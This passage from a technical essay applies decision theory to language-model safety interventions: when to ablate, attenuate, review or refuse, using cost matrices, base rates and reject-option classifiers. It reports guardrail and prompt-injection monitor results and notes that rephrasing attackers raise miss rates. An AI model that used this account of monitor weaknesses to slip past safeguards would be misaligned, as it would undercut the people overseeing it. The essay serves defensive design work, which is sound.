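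A probe's own probability also needs correcting. Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, as Bajwa and Poesio did with honest and deceptive ones, so the probe's output is correct for a base rate of one half. Elkan derives the correction for a new base rate, which amounts to multiplying the probe's odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old ones. An output of 90% from a balanced probe means odds of 9 to 1 in training, but 9 to 1,999, or 0.45%, when 1 request in 2,000 is harmful. The probe would have to output 98.8% for the corrected probability to reach the 4.04% threshold. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless requests in use each resemble their counterparts in training, which is a strong assumption when attackers choose their own wording.

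When harm is rare, lowering the false-alarm rate makes a flag much more reliable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a probe that needs little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system as a whole refuses 0.05% of real requests. Suppose the detector in the example flagged 0.05% of harmless requests and still caught 90% of harmful ones. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability p that a flagged request is harmful would then be 15%, which would make ablation clearly the better choice.

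### Estimating the costs

Nobody can look up the figures 100 and 4. The decision depends on their ratio, so an operator can start by choosing a familiar event as a yardstick. Suppose a needless refusal costs 10. At its lower setting, O'Brien and colleagues' refusal feature made the model refuse about 35 more safe prompts in every hundred, which alone would cost about 3.5 per harmless request. This cost might be lower in ordinary traffic, which has fewer adversarial prompts. On this scale, a miss that costs 100 is as bad as ten needless refusals, and many people would set the cost of a miss higher.

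It may be easier to ask people at what probability they would act than to ask them to compare the costs directly. Doctors use this approach in decision curve analysis, a way of judging medical tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an operator who would ablate only if the chance of harm were at least 1% treats the harm prevented as 99 times the benign cost. People's answers to the two kinds of question often won't match, and it is better to find that out before setting the threshold.

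Different kinds of harm need different costs. Elkan illustrates this with card fraud, where approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount. In his illustrative figures, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one loses it $20, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above 2.3%. Similarly, for a model's answers, if the benign cost stays at 4 and ablation stops 95% of harm, the threshold is 30% for a harm that costs 10 and 0.04% for one that costs 10,000. An operator with separate detectors for insults and weapons should therefore set a much lower threshold for weapons.

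Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria for grading a jailbreak, and they would also help in setting M. They are how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The comparison with existing tools is the most important for a cost matrix, because an intervention prevents only the harm that would not have happened anyway. The post describes a technique that got Anthropic's model Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could find the same ones, so blocking those answers had presumably prevented little harm. By the same logic M should rise with a model's abilities, and Anthropic did widen the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its greater skill at cyberattacks. (A safety margin, in Anthropic's usage, is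 a set of requests that the classifiers block although they are probably benign.)

The benign cost also depends on what happens after the intervention. When Fable 5's classifiers fire, a less capable model answers instead, which is usually much better for the user than a refusal. If a fallback like this cut B from 4 to 1 and stopped just as much harm, the threshold would drop to about 1%.

Small losses add up. In the million requests above, the 9,995 needless ablations produce a total loss of 39,980, about as much as 400 misses. Some of that loss may also be a safety loss. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a filter can withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needed. Their example is a security tool that excludes an unfamiliar way of spotting a vulnerability. They present this as a possibility, not as a finding about any actual filter,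 but it is still a good reason not to treat B as mere inconvenience.

### Harms that seem to have no price

Many people will object that it is improper to put costs on the worst harms, because no number of spoiled homework answers is as bad as a pandemic. *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* (Li, Tong and Li, 2020) calls it "ethically impossible" to specify the cost of telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) objects more mildly that anxiety and pain in medical screening are hard to cost precisely.

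Operators who object to putting a number on harm still have to set a threshold. Treating the harm as infinitely bad sets the threshold at zero, which means ablating on every request, because every request has some chance of being harmful. Ablation still lets 5% of harmful answers through, so these operators would have to switch the model off. Anyone who keeps it running has accepted some risk in return for some benefit.

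A very high cost for missed harm can still justify something close to a blanket rule. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, an unflagged request has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being harmful. If a miss costs more than about 83,000, the operator should ablate on unflagged requests too, and the detector no longer affects the decision. But catastrophic requests are surely much rarer than 1 in 2,000, and at 1 in 10 million the threshold rises to over 400 million.

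The operator can avoid this by applying the blanket rule only to a subject where harmful requests are concentrated. Anthropic did this with biology when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at first because misuse could be catastrophic, even though it knew that most of the people affected would be legitimate users. These safeguards use classifiers to reroute requests instead of editing a feature, but the trade-off is the same. Anthropic said at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions overall.

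Even then, Anthropic decided against holding the model back until the safeguards were better, because that would have delayed access by weeks or months. In August it retrained the biology classifier to recognise more harmless requests, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The retraining let the company block less without deciding that a catastrophe would be less harmful.

The objection does have force against false precision. If informed people's estimates of M run from a thousand to a billion, multiplying the average by a tiny and uncertain probability produces a number that nobody should trust. In that situation it helps to work backwards, and ask what M would have to be for ablation to pay:

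| Base rate | p after a flag | Ablate on flagged requests if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 15% | 23 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4.3% | 94 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 468 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 4,678 |

If everyone agrees that a miss costs between 200 and 1,000, ablation is right at 1 in 2,000 and wrong at 1 in 100,000, whatever the exact figure. At 1 in 10,000, the choice depends on where in that range the cost falls. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) similarly advises recommending the medical test with the highest benefit across a range of preferences.

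The operator should fix the range before looking at the results, so as not to be tempted by one that favours a preferred answer. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but bases its interpretation on a 5% to 30% range chosen in advance. A missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral at the 5% threshold and about 2.3 times as much at 30%.

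### Ceilings, budgets and the prices they imply

The other way to avoid assigning a numerical weight to each error is to limit one kind and minimize the other, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson approach. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) limits misses by searching for a system prompt that lets the most benign requests through while keeping the rate of missed attacks below a set level. An operator can instead limit false alarms, say to 1% of harmless requests, and catch as much harm as that limit allows.

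A false-alarm budget is easier to set because it requires only harmless traffic, which is plentiful. According to the misuse-monitoring benchmark, which uses this method, a threshold set on benign traffic gives the same false-alarm rate however common misuse is. A very small budget may be impossible to meet, though. If 2% of harmless requests receive the detector's highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 2%.

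A ceiling on missed harm needs care over which rate it limits. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that get through. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) instead uses the false omission rate, which is the share of requests judged safe that are actually harmful. When harm is rare, the false omission rate is tiny whatever the operator does. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, an operator could switch the detector off and still meet a 0.1% ceiling on the false omission rate, because only 0.05% of all requests are harmful.

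A ceiling on the miss rate implies a cost for each miss, which can differ from the one in the cost matrix. In the running example, 14.5% of harmful requests still get a harmful answer: the 10% that the detector doesn't flag, and 5% of the 90% that it does. Suppose company policy sets a ceiling of 10%. To meet it, the operator lowers the detector's threshold until it catches 95% of harmful requests, but the detector then also flags 3% of harmless ones. The overall miss rate falls to 9.75%. Per million requests at a base rate of 1 in 2,000, the change prevents about 24 more harmful answers and ablates on 19,990 more harmless requests, at a benign cost of 79,960. That is about 3,370 for each harmful answer prevented, over 30 times the cost of 100 that the cost matrix assigns to a miss.

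The link between ceilings and prices is exact in theory. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, start from the problem of minimising one error while holding another below a ceiling. They then use a standard technique, the Lagrangian, which moves the ceiling into the quantity being minimised. With two classes and the miss rate under the ceiling, that quantity becomes

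false-alarm rate + λ × (miss rate − ceiling),

where λ (lambda) is a penalty that rises until the ceiling holds. For any fixed λ, this is a cost-sensitive problem. Its ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is λ multiplied by the harmless share of requests and divided by the harmful share.

Because of that last factor, an operator who sets a ceiling still has to think about base rates. If harm becomes five times rarer while the ceiling and the detector stay the same, λ doesn't change but the implied weight on a miss rises fivefold. At 1 in 10,000, the 10% ceiling would imply a weight of about 16,800 on each extra harmful answer prevented. The operator might accept that weight for help with a bioweapon but not for a rude joke. It is worth calculating the weight before adopting the ceiling, and revising whichever of the two looks wrong.

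Li and colleagues also find a one-to-one match between ceilings on the miss rate and costs, but only when the true error rates are known. With finite data, an operator who adjusts the costs until the measured miss rate falls below the ceiling can't be sure that the true rate is below it too. Huang explains that the true rate is likely to be above the ceiling, because a classifier fitted to meet the ceiling exactly on a sample also fits chance patterns in that sample. In his simulations, a classifier tuned to catch 95% of cases caught fewer than 95% of new ones on average. The operator can correct the threshold so that the ceiling holds on average, or tighten it further so that the ceiling holds with high probability. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) offers both options for monitors of language models. The stricter option seems right for serious harms, and the extra false alarms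 it causes belong in the benign cost.

### Stating which errors are acceptable

Amer and colleagues, writing in November 2026, argue that "never output X" is the wrong way to write a policy when X depends on what a text means or does. They prove that if a model can produce any finite string, a guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. For many rules about what a program does, no such algorithm exists. Any guard for such a rule will block some permitted outputs or pass some forbidden ones, so whoever writes the policy has to choose which mistakes to tolerate.

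The advice is to state a tolerated error rate, along with the distribution of use and the adversary it assumes. The proof gives this advice less support than it first appears to. The paper makes clear that the proof does not apply to a model with a maximum output length, which every deployed model has, and that it sets no minimum on the average error rate. The measured error rates of actual detectors are a better reason to accept the advice.

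An error rate means little unless we also know the traffic and the adversary. The detector's 1% false-alarm rate might hold for general chat but be 20% on a service for toxicologists. The probability that a flagged request is harmful also depends on the base rate of harmful requests. The 14.5% miss rate applies to people who ask once. If an attacker can rephrase a request, and each attempt has an independent 14.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 54%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a determined attacker also learns from each failure.

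Rare attackers can account for most of the expected loss. Amer and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the expected loss per request by multiplying the chance that the user is an adversary, the chance that the adversary succeeds, and the resulting loss. If one request in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes a loss of 1,000,000, the bound is 0.5 per request. In the running example, where the base rate of ordinary misuse is 1 in 2,000, doing nothing about it gives an expected loss of 0.05 per request. An average over ordinary traffic would miss the larger risk from attackers, so an operator who expects them needs a separate row of figures for them, with a miss rate measured under attack.

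## When a partial intervention beats both extremes

If the operator always picks the better of doing nothing and ablating, the expected cost is highest where the two are equal. In the running example, that happens at a 4.04% chance of harm, where each has an expected cost of about 4 per request. Any third action with a lower expected cost at that point would be better than both. The operator could weaken the feature instead of removing it, or pass the request to someone better placed to judge it. There is hardly any theory about weakening features, but researchers have studied classifiers that defer on hard cases since the 1950s, and much of what they found carries over.

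### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard result on classifiers with a reject option, which lets them withhold a decision at a known loss. A classifier should reject whenever its best available decision has a higher expected loss than rejecting. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a correct decision has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2. If the classifier gives its best guess an 85% probability, that guess has an expected loss of 0.15, so the classifier should decide. If the probability is only 75%, the expected loss is 0.25 and it should reject. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so rejecting is never worthwhile if its loss is above 0.5.

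Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, show that Chow's rule for two classes amounts to two ordinary cost-sensitive decisions. One is whether the probability of the positive class is above 80%, and the other is whether it is above 20%. If it is above 20% but not above 80%, the classifier rejects the case. The classifier doesn't need the exact probability, only whether it is above each threshold.

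Chow's original rule treats all errors alike, so it suits safety poorly. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) extends it to errors with different costs. The classifier scores each case, calls it negative below a lower threshold and positive above an upper one, and rejects anything in between. Tortorella finds the thresholds from the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases wrongly called positive as a single threshold moves. The costs and the base rate determine two slopes, and each threshold lies where a line of the matching slope touches the curve's outer edge.

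The calculated lower threshold is sometimes higher than the upper one, and then rejecting is never the best option. The base rate cancels when the two slopes are compared, so only the payoffs determine whether rejecting can ever be best. In practice, some cases must also score between the two thresholds.

Tortorella tested a classifier that could reject cases on a dataset of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes. Each rejection carried a penalty of 12.5 throughout. When the penalty was 50 for a missed case and 25 for a false alarm, rejecting cases had no benefit. Rejection became worthwhile when those two penalties doubled, and the classifier then rejected 15% of the diabetic women and 18% of the healthy ones. With penalties of 400 for a missed case and 200 for a false alarm, it rejected 70% of the diabetic women and 57% of the healthy ones.

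The paper reports that rejection improved the outcome in all three cases where the rule allowed it, but those figures seem to contain an error. The formula weights each class by its frequency, while the reported utilities with rejection match sums that omit the weights. Recomputed from the published rates, the utilities with rejection are about 5, −4 and −11 for missed-case costs of 100, 200 and 400, compared with about 9, −7 and −40 without it. So rejection did worse at the lowest cost and much better at the highest. The test set had only about 77 women, so the loss at the lowest cost could easily be chance.

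### Why attenuation is not a rejection

A half-strength edit and a classifier's rejection are both used when it is unclear whether a request is harmful, but they have different consequences. A classifier that rejects a case gives no answer, so the penalty is the same whether or not the request was harmful. A model with a half-strength edit still answers, so the outcome depends on the request. If the request was harmless, the user gets a slightly worse answer, and if it was harmful, the user may well get a harmful answer.

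Yao's three-way decision model covers this more generally, since it allows the middle action to have different losses for positive and negative cases. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) restates Yao's thresholds and the condition for a middle region to exist, and applies the model to robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Work on feature editing does not seem to have used the result, but applying it to attenuation takes only a few lines of algebra.

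### The condition for attenuation to be worth having

Suppose that, in the running example, half-strength attenuation stops 47.5% of harmful answers, half as many as ablation, and has a cost of 1 on a harmless request, a quarter of ablation's cost. This adds a third row to the cost matrix.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Attenuate (s = 0.5) | 52.5 | 1 |
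| Ablate (s = 1) | 5 | 4 |

Attenuating has an expected cost of 52.5p + (1 − p). It beats doing nothing when 47.5p > 1 − p, which means p is above 2.06%. Compared with attenuating, ablating lowers the cost of a harmful request by another 47.5 units but raises the cost of a harmless one by 3. Ablating is therefore better than attenuating when 47.5p > 3(1 − p), which means p is above 5.94%. Attenuating is the best of the three options when p is between 2.06% and 5.94%.

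| Probability of harm | Do nothing | Attenuate | Ablate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.00 | 2.03 | 4.02 |
| 4.3% | 4.31 | 3.22 | 4.04 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 6.15 | 4.10 |

At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, flagged requests have a 4.3% chance of harm, which falls inside the band. For these requests, attenuating results in about a fifth less loss than ablating.

The general case uses the same steps. Write e½ for the share of harmful answers that the half-strength edit stops and B½ for its benign cost, and keep e and B for ablation and M for the cost of a miss. Attenuating beats doing nothing when

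p/(1 − p) > B½/(e½M),

and ablating beats attenuating when

p/(1 − p) > (B − B½)/((e − e½)M).

Attenuation is best for some value of p only if the threshold for starting to attenuate is lower than the threshold for moving on to ablation. M divides both thresholds, so it cancels from the comparison, and what remains simplifies to

B½/e½ < B/e.

Half-strength attenuation can be the best choice only if its benign cost per unit of harm prevented is lower than ablation's. In the example, this ratio is 1/0.475, or about 2.1, for attenuation and 4/0.95, or about 4.2, for ablation. If attenuation stopped only 20% of harmful answers, its ratio would be 5 and it would never be the best choice. It would start to beat doing nothing at 4.8%, but ablation would already have overtaken it at 3.8%. With a benign cost of 1, attenuation has to stop more than 23.75% of harmful answers to ever be the best choice.

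Comparing attenuation with random ablation makes it clearer why M drops out. Ablating on a random half of requests also stops 47.5% of harmful answers, at an average benign cost of 2. Attenuation prevents the same harm at a benign cost of 1, so it is better however bad the harm is. In the version where half strength stops only 20%, ablating on a random 21% of requests matches it at an average benign cost of 0.84, so random ablation is better. A soft intervention is worth including in the policy only if it does better than applying the hard one at random.

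So developers can find out whether a given attenuation is worth having before anyone agrees on the price of a miss. They need two measurements for each edit, and the argument about values can wait. The price is still needed to decide when to use it:

| Cost of a miss | Attenuate when p is between |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17.4% and 38.7% |
| 100 | 2.06% and 5.94% |
| 1,000 | 0.21% and 0.63% |

For a request with a 4.3% chance of harm, attenuating is best if a miss costs between 47 and 140. With only two actions, the operator would have to decide whether a miss costs more or less than 94, and people who agreed that it costs about 100 could easily choose different actions.

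The cancellation assumes that the harmful answers an attenuation stops are, on average, as bad as the ones it lets through. If half strength mostly stops the mild ones, 47.5% of harmful answers might account for only 20% of the harm, and the edit would fail the test. Counting answers could also understate the benefit, since an attenuated answer that still counts as harmful may be vaguer and less useful to an attacker than the original. Where severity varies a lot, e and e½ should be shares of harm rather than of answers.

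### Published settings and total costs

The test works for any milder and stronger setting of an edit, including edits that increase a protective feature, such as O'Brien and colleagues' refusal feature. On equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, forcing that feature to 10 caused 1.07 needless refusals for each extra unsafe prompt refused, which passes the test, and forcing it to 12 caused 1.66.

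The step from 10 to 12 looks worse on its own, because it adds 5.2 needless refusals for each extra unsafe prompt it catches. If there is one unsafe prompt for every 100 safe ones, the milder setting is best when a miss is as bad as 107 to 525 needless refusals. Below that range, leaving the feature alone is better, and above it, the stronger setting is better. These limits count only refusals. The stronger setting also reduces accuracy more, which would raise the upper limit.

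In total cost, attenuation does well in the running example. Per million requests at a base rate of 1 in 2,000:

| Policy | Harmful answers that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 500 | 50,000 |
| Ablate when flagged | 73 | 47,230 |
| Attenuate when flagged | 286 | 38,620 |

The policy with the lowest total loss in this table lets through almost four times as many harmful answers as ablation does. Its total is lower because it spares about 10,000 harmless users most of a small loss. This trade follows from setting M, the loss from a miss, at 100. Anyone who finds it unacceptable probably puts that loss above 140, and should raise M instead of keeping it and overruling the result.

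Attenuation also makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the estimated base rate. When the only options were ablating and doing nothing, a small overestimate was enough to make ablation a mistake. Attenuating flagged requests is the best of the three actions at any base rate between about 1 in 4,280 and 1 in 1,430. At 1 in 10,000, doing nothing is best, with a loss of 10,000, but attenuating raises the loss only to 15,724, while ablating raises it to 41,446.

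### Handing the request over

The operator can also use genuine rejection, which means sending the request to a human reviewer. Suppose the reviewer always decides correctly, at a fixed cost that covers wages and the user's wait. If that cost is 3, the operator should never ablate, because ablation always costs at least 4. The operator should do nothing below 2.06%, attenuate from there up to 3.9%, and send everything above that for review. If a review costs 4.5, ablation is still the best choice from 5.94% to 50%, and review is best above that.

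| Cost of a review | Do nothing | Attenuate | Ablate | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | below 1.5% | never | never | above 1.5% |
| 3 | below 2.06% | 2.06% to 3.9% | never | above 3.9% |
| 4.5 | below 2.06% | 2.06% to 5.94% | 5.94% to 50% | above 50% |
| 6 | below 2.06% | 2.06% to 5.94% | above 5.94% | never |

Without the option to refuse, the most obviously harmful requests go to a reviewer, because ablation still lets 5% of harmful answers through. On a request that is certain to be harmful, ablation therefore has an expected cost of 5, compared with 4.5 for a review. In practice the operator can also refuse. If a needless refusal costs 10, as on the scale used earlier, and a refusal stops all the harm, then refusing has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). That beats a review costing 4.5 once p is above 55%, and one costing 3 once p is above 70%. With refusal available, review is again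 the best choice in the middle of the range, as in Chow's analysis.

When 1 in 2,000 requests is harmful and each review costs 3, reviewing flagged requests lowers the total cost to 36,335. The saving over attenuation is small, but only 50 harmful answers get through instead of 286. An operator unsure whether M should be higher would surely prefer review, though it requires 10,445 reviews per million requests.

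The assumption that the reviewer is perfect matters a great deal. Suppose a reviewer costs 3, clears 5% of harmful requests and turns away 10% of harmless ones, which would be respectable error rates for a tired person reading requests all day. The expected cost of a review becomes 3 + 5p + (1 − p), or 4 + 4p. Ablating costs 4 + p, so the reviewer is now worse than ablation whenever p is above zero.

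Systems that hand over a decision often ask the user to make it. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents with four responses: allow an action, allow it but give the agent feedback to correct itself, pause for the user's approval, or block it. Feedback is the closest of these to attenuation, because the agent keeps working. The system cut successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the agent's model, and met its target for usefulness on harmless tasks. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much feedback and user approval contributed. The system's owner decides in advance which violation leads to which response, and if several checks disagree, the system applies the strictest response. These rules are simple and predictable, but they don't account for how much harm each kind of error would do.

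Asking the user makes sense when the danger comes from another source, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, but it does little against a user who wants the harmful answer. Derner accounts for this in the robot system by assigning a penalty of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and, for asking a question, 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. Asking has a higher penalty when the instruction is unsafe because a person who insists may talk the robot into executing it. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should go ahead when it is more than 94.7% sure that the instruction is clear, refuse when it is less than 40% sure, and otherwise ask.

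Derner tested this gate with small language models on written instructions. On household tasks, its mean cost per instruction was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for three alternatives. Two of these simply prompted the model, one of them with the costs stated. The gate carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, though this is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. On new kinds of task with the same settings, its cost was significantly lower in about half of the comparisons and never significantly higher. The gate needs eleven model outputs per decision, compared with one for a direct prompt.

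### Does selective review pay?

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* tests whether a second check on doubtful prompts improves on a simple filter. Jev is a model that returns a probability in answer to a developer's question, here whether a prompt is harmful. It screened prompts for a small Qwen model. The simple filter blocked every prompt that scored at least 0.5. The selective version blocked prompts that scored at least 0.9 and let through those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the Qwen model wrote an answer, and Jev scored that answer without seeing the prompt.

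The test used 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. The last two rows come from retuning both systems to refuse the same share of safe prompts.

| Policy | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | none |
| Block at 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | none |
| Review from 0.3 to 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Block at 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | none |
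| Review from 0.6 to 0.8 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

At the original settings, the better choice depends on the costs of errors. If a miss costs 100 and a needless refusal costs 10, selective review is better when fewer than about 18% of requests are harmful, which is true of almost any real service. But this comparison overstates its advantage, because moving the simple filter's threshold to 0.765 gives the same rate of needless refusals as selective review and fewer harmful answers, without any reviews. When selective review is also retuned, it beats the retuned filter by about five prompts out of 720.

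Even that gain may not be real, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts. When they chose them on 60% of the data and tested on the rest, the tuned "selective" policy had no review band left, and both policies answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14% of safe ones. (They had tuned for at most 10%.)

The second check, on the answers, was not very accurate. At the original settings, Jev reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13. A person who read those 13 judged seven harmful and six safe. One of the six safe answers was about choking an opponent in judo. Jev had scored the prompt 0.88 and then scored the answer 0.80. A reviewer can't correct errors it shares with the first judge, and here the same model did both jobs. The measure of harm is also rough, because the study counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as harmful. In a sample of 40 such answers from the unfiltered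 model, six were safe.

Results were worse still in a study of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) paired each of three lightweight detectors with a GPT-5.5 reviewer and tested them on 47,611 examples. To get misses down to 1%, each detector had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer, and the system then blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs. Adding a detector also saved almost no time, as the fastest combination averaged 3.7 seconds per input, compared with 3.9 seconds for the reviewer alone.

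This happened mostly because the detectors were weak on unfamiliar attacks, which left many attacks among the inputs that looked safest, and because the researchers had set the reviewer to avoid misses however many false alarms that caused. The reviewer flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs in the examples used to tune it. Almost any policy that relies on such a reviewer will produce similar false alarms.

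The study assigns a cost of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a miss and 0.5 to a review, which gives a cost of 1.35 to 1.39 per input at the 1% target. Since 88% of the inputs were attacks, blocking everything without review would have cost only 0.12 per input. Lan and colleagues warn against applying their costs to real traffic, but it is still worth comparing any review scheme with the simplest alternatives, such as blocking everything, at the base rate of attacks it will face in use.

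### When the probability is wrong

These thresholds assume p is known. An operator who is unsure about p can use its mean, because every expected cost here is linear in p. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 7.6%, the operator should act as if it were 4.3%. Uncertainty about p is therefore not by itself a reason to choose the partial intervention.

Uncertainty about p can be a reason to attenuate for someone who wants to limit worst-case regret, which is the most an action could cost beyond the best action. If p could be anywhere from 1% to 8%, the worst-case regret is 3.9 for doing nothing, 3.0 for ablating, and 1.0 for attenuating. That advantage depends on the range, however. If p might be as high as 20%, the worst-case regret from attenuating is 7.1, and ablating becomes the more cautious choice.

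A detector that is wrong in a consistent direction does more damage. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors. They propose a separate reject threshold for each class and report better results on remote-sensing images. The same idea applies to the thresholds for attenuation and ablation. A detector might report 4% for requests whose real chance of harm is 2%, yet be accurate at 6%. No single correction to M would fix this, but moving the lower threshold would.

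In practice, this means choosing the two thresholds by testing candidates on labelled requests and adding up the costs, rather than by putting the detector's output into a formula. Tortorella's method does this, since it works from raw scores. The result of Charoenphakdee and colleagues also supports this approach. With three actions, a developer only needs to know whether a request's probability of being harmful is above or below 2.06% and 5.94%, and so could train one classifier for each boundary. Getting enough data is difficult, because 1,000 requests near the lower threshold would include only about 21 harmful ones, too few for a precise estimate.

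Ordinary recalibration can correct the thresholds, but it can't make the detector better at telling attacks from harmless text. Temperature scaling, the standard method, divides the detector's log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled examples. In the prompt-injection study, the larger of two Prompt Guard detectors assigned an average attack probability of 1.1% to the attacks it missed at a threshold of 0.5. Scaling raised that average to 28.7%, which would move a typical missed attack from "do nothing" to "ablate" under the thresholds in the running example. But scaling keeps all inputs in the same order, so it also raises the probability of every harmless input that had the same score.

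A middle band also needs a detector with enough gradations. Derner tested gates that asked a model the same question ten times and counted the votes. The vote was often unanimous, so most instructions that looked clear got the same probability. If that probability is just under the 94.7% needed to go ahead, the robot asks about every clear instruction. This happened with two of the six model set-ups. On one benchmark, those gates had a cost of 0.49 per instruction, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for the full method, which adds graded scores to the vote. The on/off detector in the running example has the same weakness. It gives every flagged request a 4.3% chance of harm, so an error in that figure can put all 10,445 of them in the wrong band.

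### When nobody knows the cost of a review

It is often easier to measure reviewers' time than to put a price on it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares Chow's approach with two that need no cost for rejecting. Bounded abstention limits the share of cases the classifier may reject and minimises the expected cost of errors on the rest. Bounded improvement limits the expected cost of errors on the cases the classifier decides and rejects as few as possible. The paper proves that all three lead to the same kind of policy. For each case, the classifier finds the decision with the lowest expected cost. It makes that decision if the cost is below a threshold, rejects the case if the cost is above it, and chooses randomly between the two if the cost is exactly at the threshold.

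When harm is rare, a single limit on the overall rejection rate can lead a classifier to reject most of the harmful cases. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested such a limit on abalone data in which 8% of cases were positive. With an overall limit of 30% and equal error costs, the classifier rejected 73% of the positive cases and 27% of the negative ones. It caught 26% of the positives it did decide. The paper's own method sets a separate limit for each class, and it caught 83% with both limits at 30%. Much of the gap came from the assumption of equal costs, because the single-limit method caught 73% when a missed positive cost twice as much as a false alarm.

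When rejected cases go to a safety reviewer, the lopsided result may not be bad. If the reviewer is reliable, the harmful requests are the ones that should go to review, and capping their number would be counterproductive. Separate limits make more sense when rejected cases go unanswered.

The random choice in Franc and colleagues' result has a practical use in the running example. Suppose reviewers can handle 5,000 requests per million. The detector flags 10,445, all with the same 4.3% chance of harm, so the operator has no basis for preferring one to another and should review a random 48% of them and attenuate the rest. Attenuating a flagged request costs 3.22, so the operator should add review capacity only if each extra review costs no more than that. If a review costs 3, each extra one saves 0.22.

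## Choosing the strength

The running example used half strength for the attenuation, but the strength s can take any value from 0 to 1. The best choice depends on how both errors change with s. Dose curves describe these changes. One gives the share of harmful answers that the edit stops at each strength, and another gives the harm to benign answers.

Two simple curves pass through all the figures used so far. Suppose that at strength s the edit stops a share 0.95s of harmful answers, which rises in a straight line, and that the benign cost is 4s², which rises slowly at first and then faster. At s = 0.5 the edit stops 47.5% of harmful answers with a benign cost of 1, and at s = 1 it stops 95% with a benign cost of 4.

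### The best strength in the running example

A request with probability p of harm has an expected cost of

100p(1 − 0.95s) + 4(1 − p)s².

Each small increase in s reduces the first term at a steady rate of 95p. It also increases the second term, at a rate of 8(1 − p)s, which is close to zero for a weak edit and grows with strength. It pays to keep increasing s until the two rates are equal, which happens at

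s = 95p / (8(1 − p)) ≈ 11.9 × p/(1 − p).

The best strength is therefore 11.9 times the odds of harm, up to a maximum of 1. For a flagged request with a 4.3% chance of harm, the best strength is 0.53, which gives an expected cost of 3.21. Full ablation is best when the chance of harm is above 7.8%.

| Probability of harm | Best strength | Expected cost | Cost of the best of the three earlier actions |
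|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.94 | 1.00 (do nothing) |
| 2% | 0.24 | 1.77 | 2.00 (do nothing) |
| 4.3% | 0.53 | 3.21 | 3.22 (attenuate) |
| 6% | 0.76 | 3.84 | 4.06 (ablate) |
| 10% | 1 | 4.10 | 4.10 (ablate) |

A continuous dial reduces the loss surprisingly little compared with the three fixed settings. The reduction is largest at the two thresholds where the three-action policy switches, at about 0.24 per request. Missing the best strength by an amount d adds 4(1 − p)d² to the loss, which is tiny when d is small. With five settings (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), the added loss never exceeds about 0.06.

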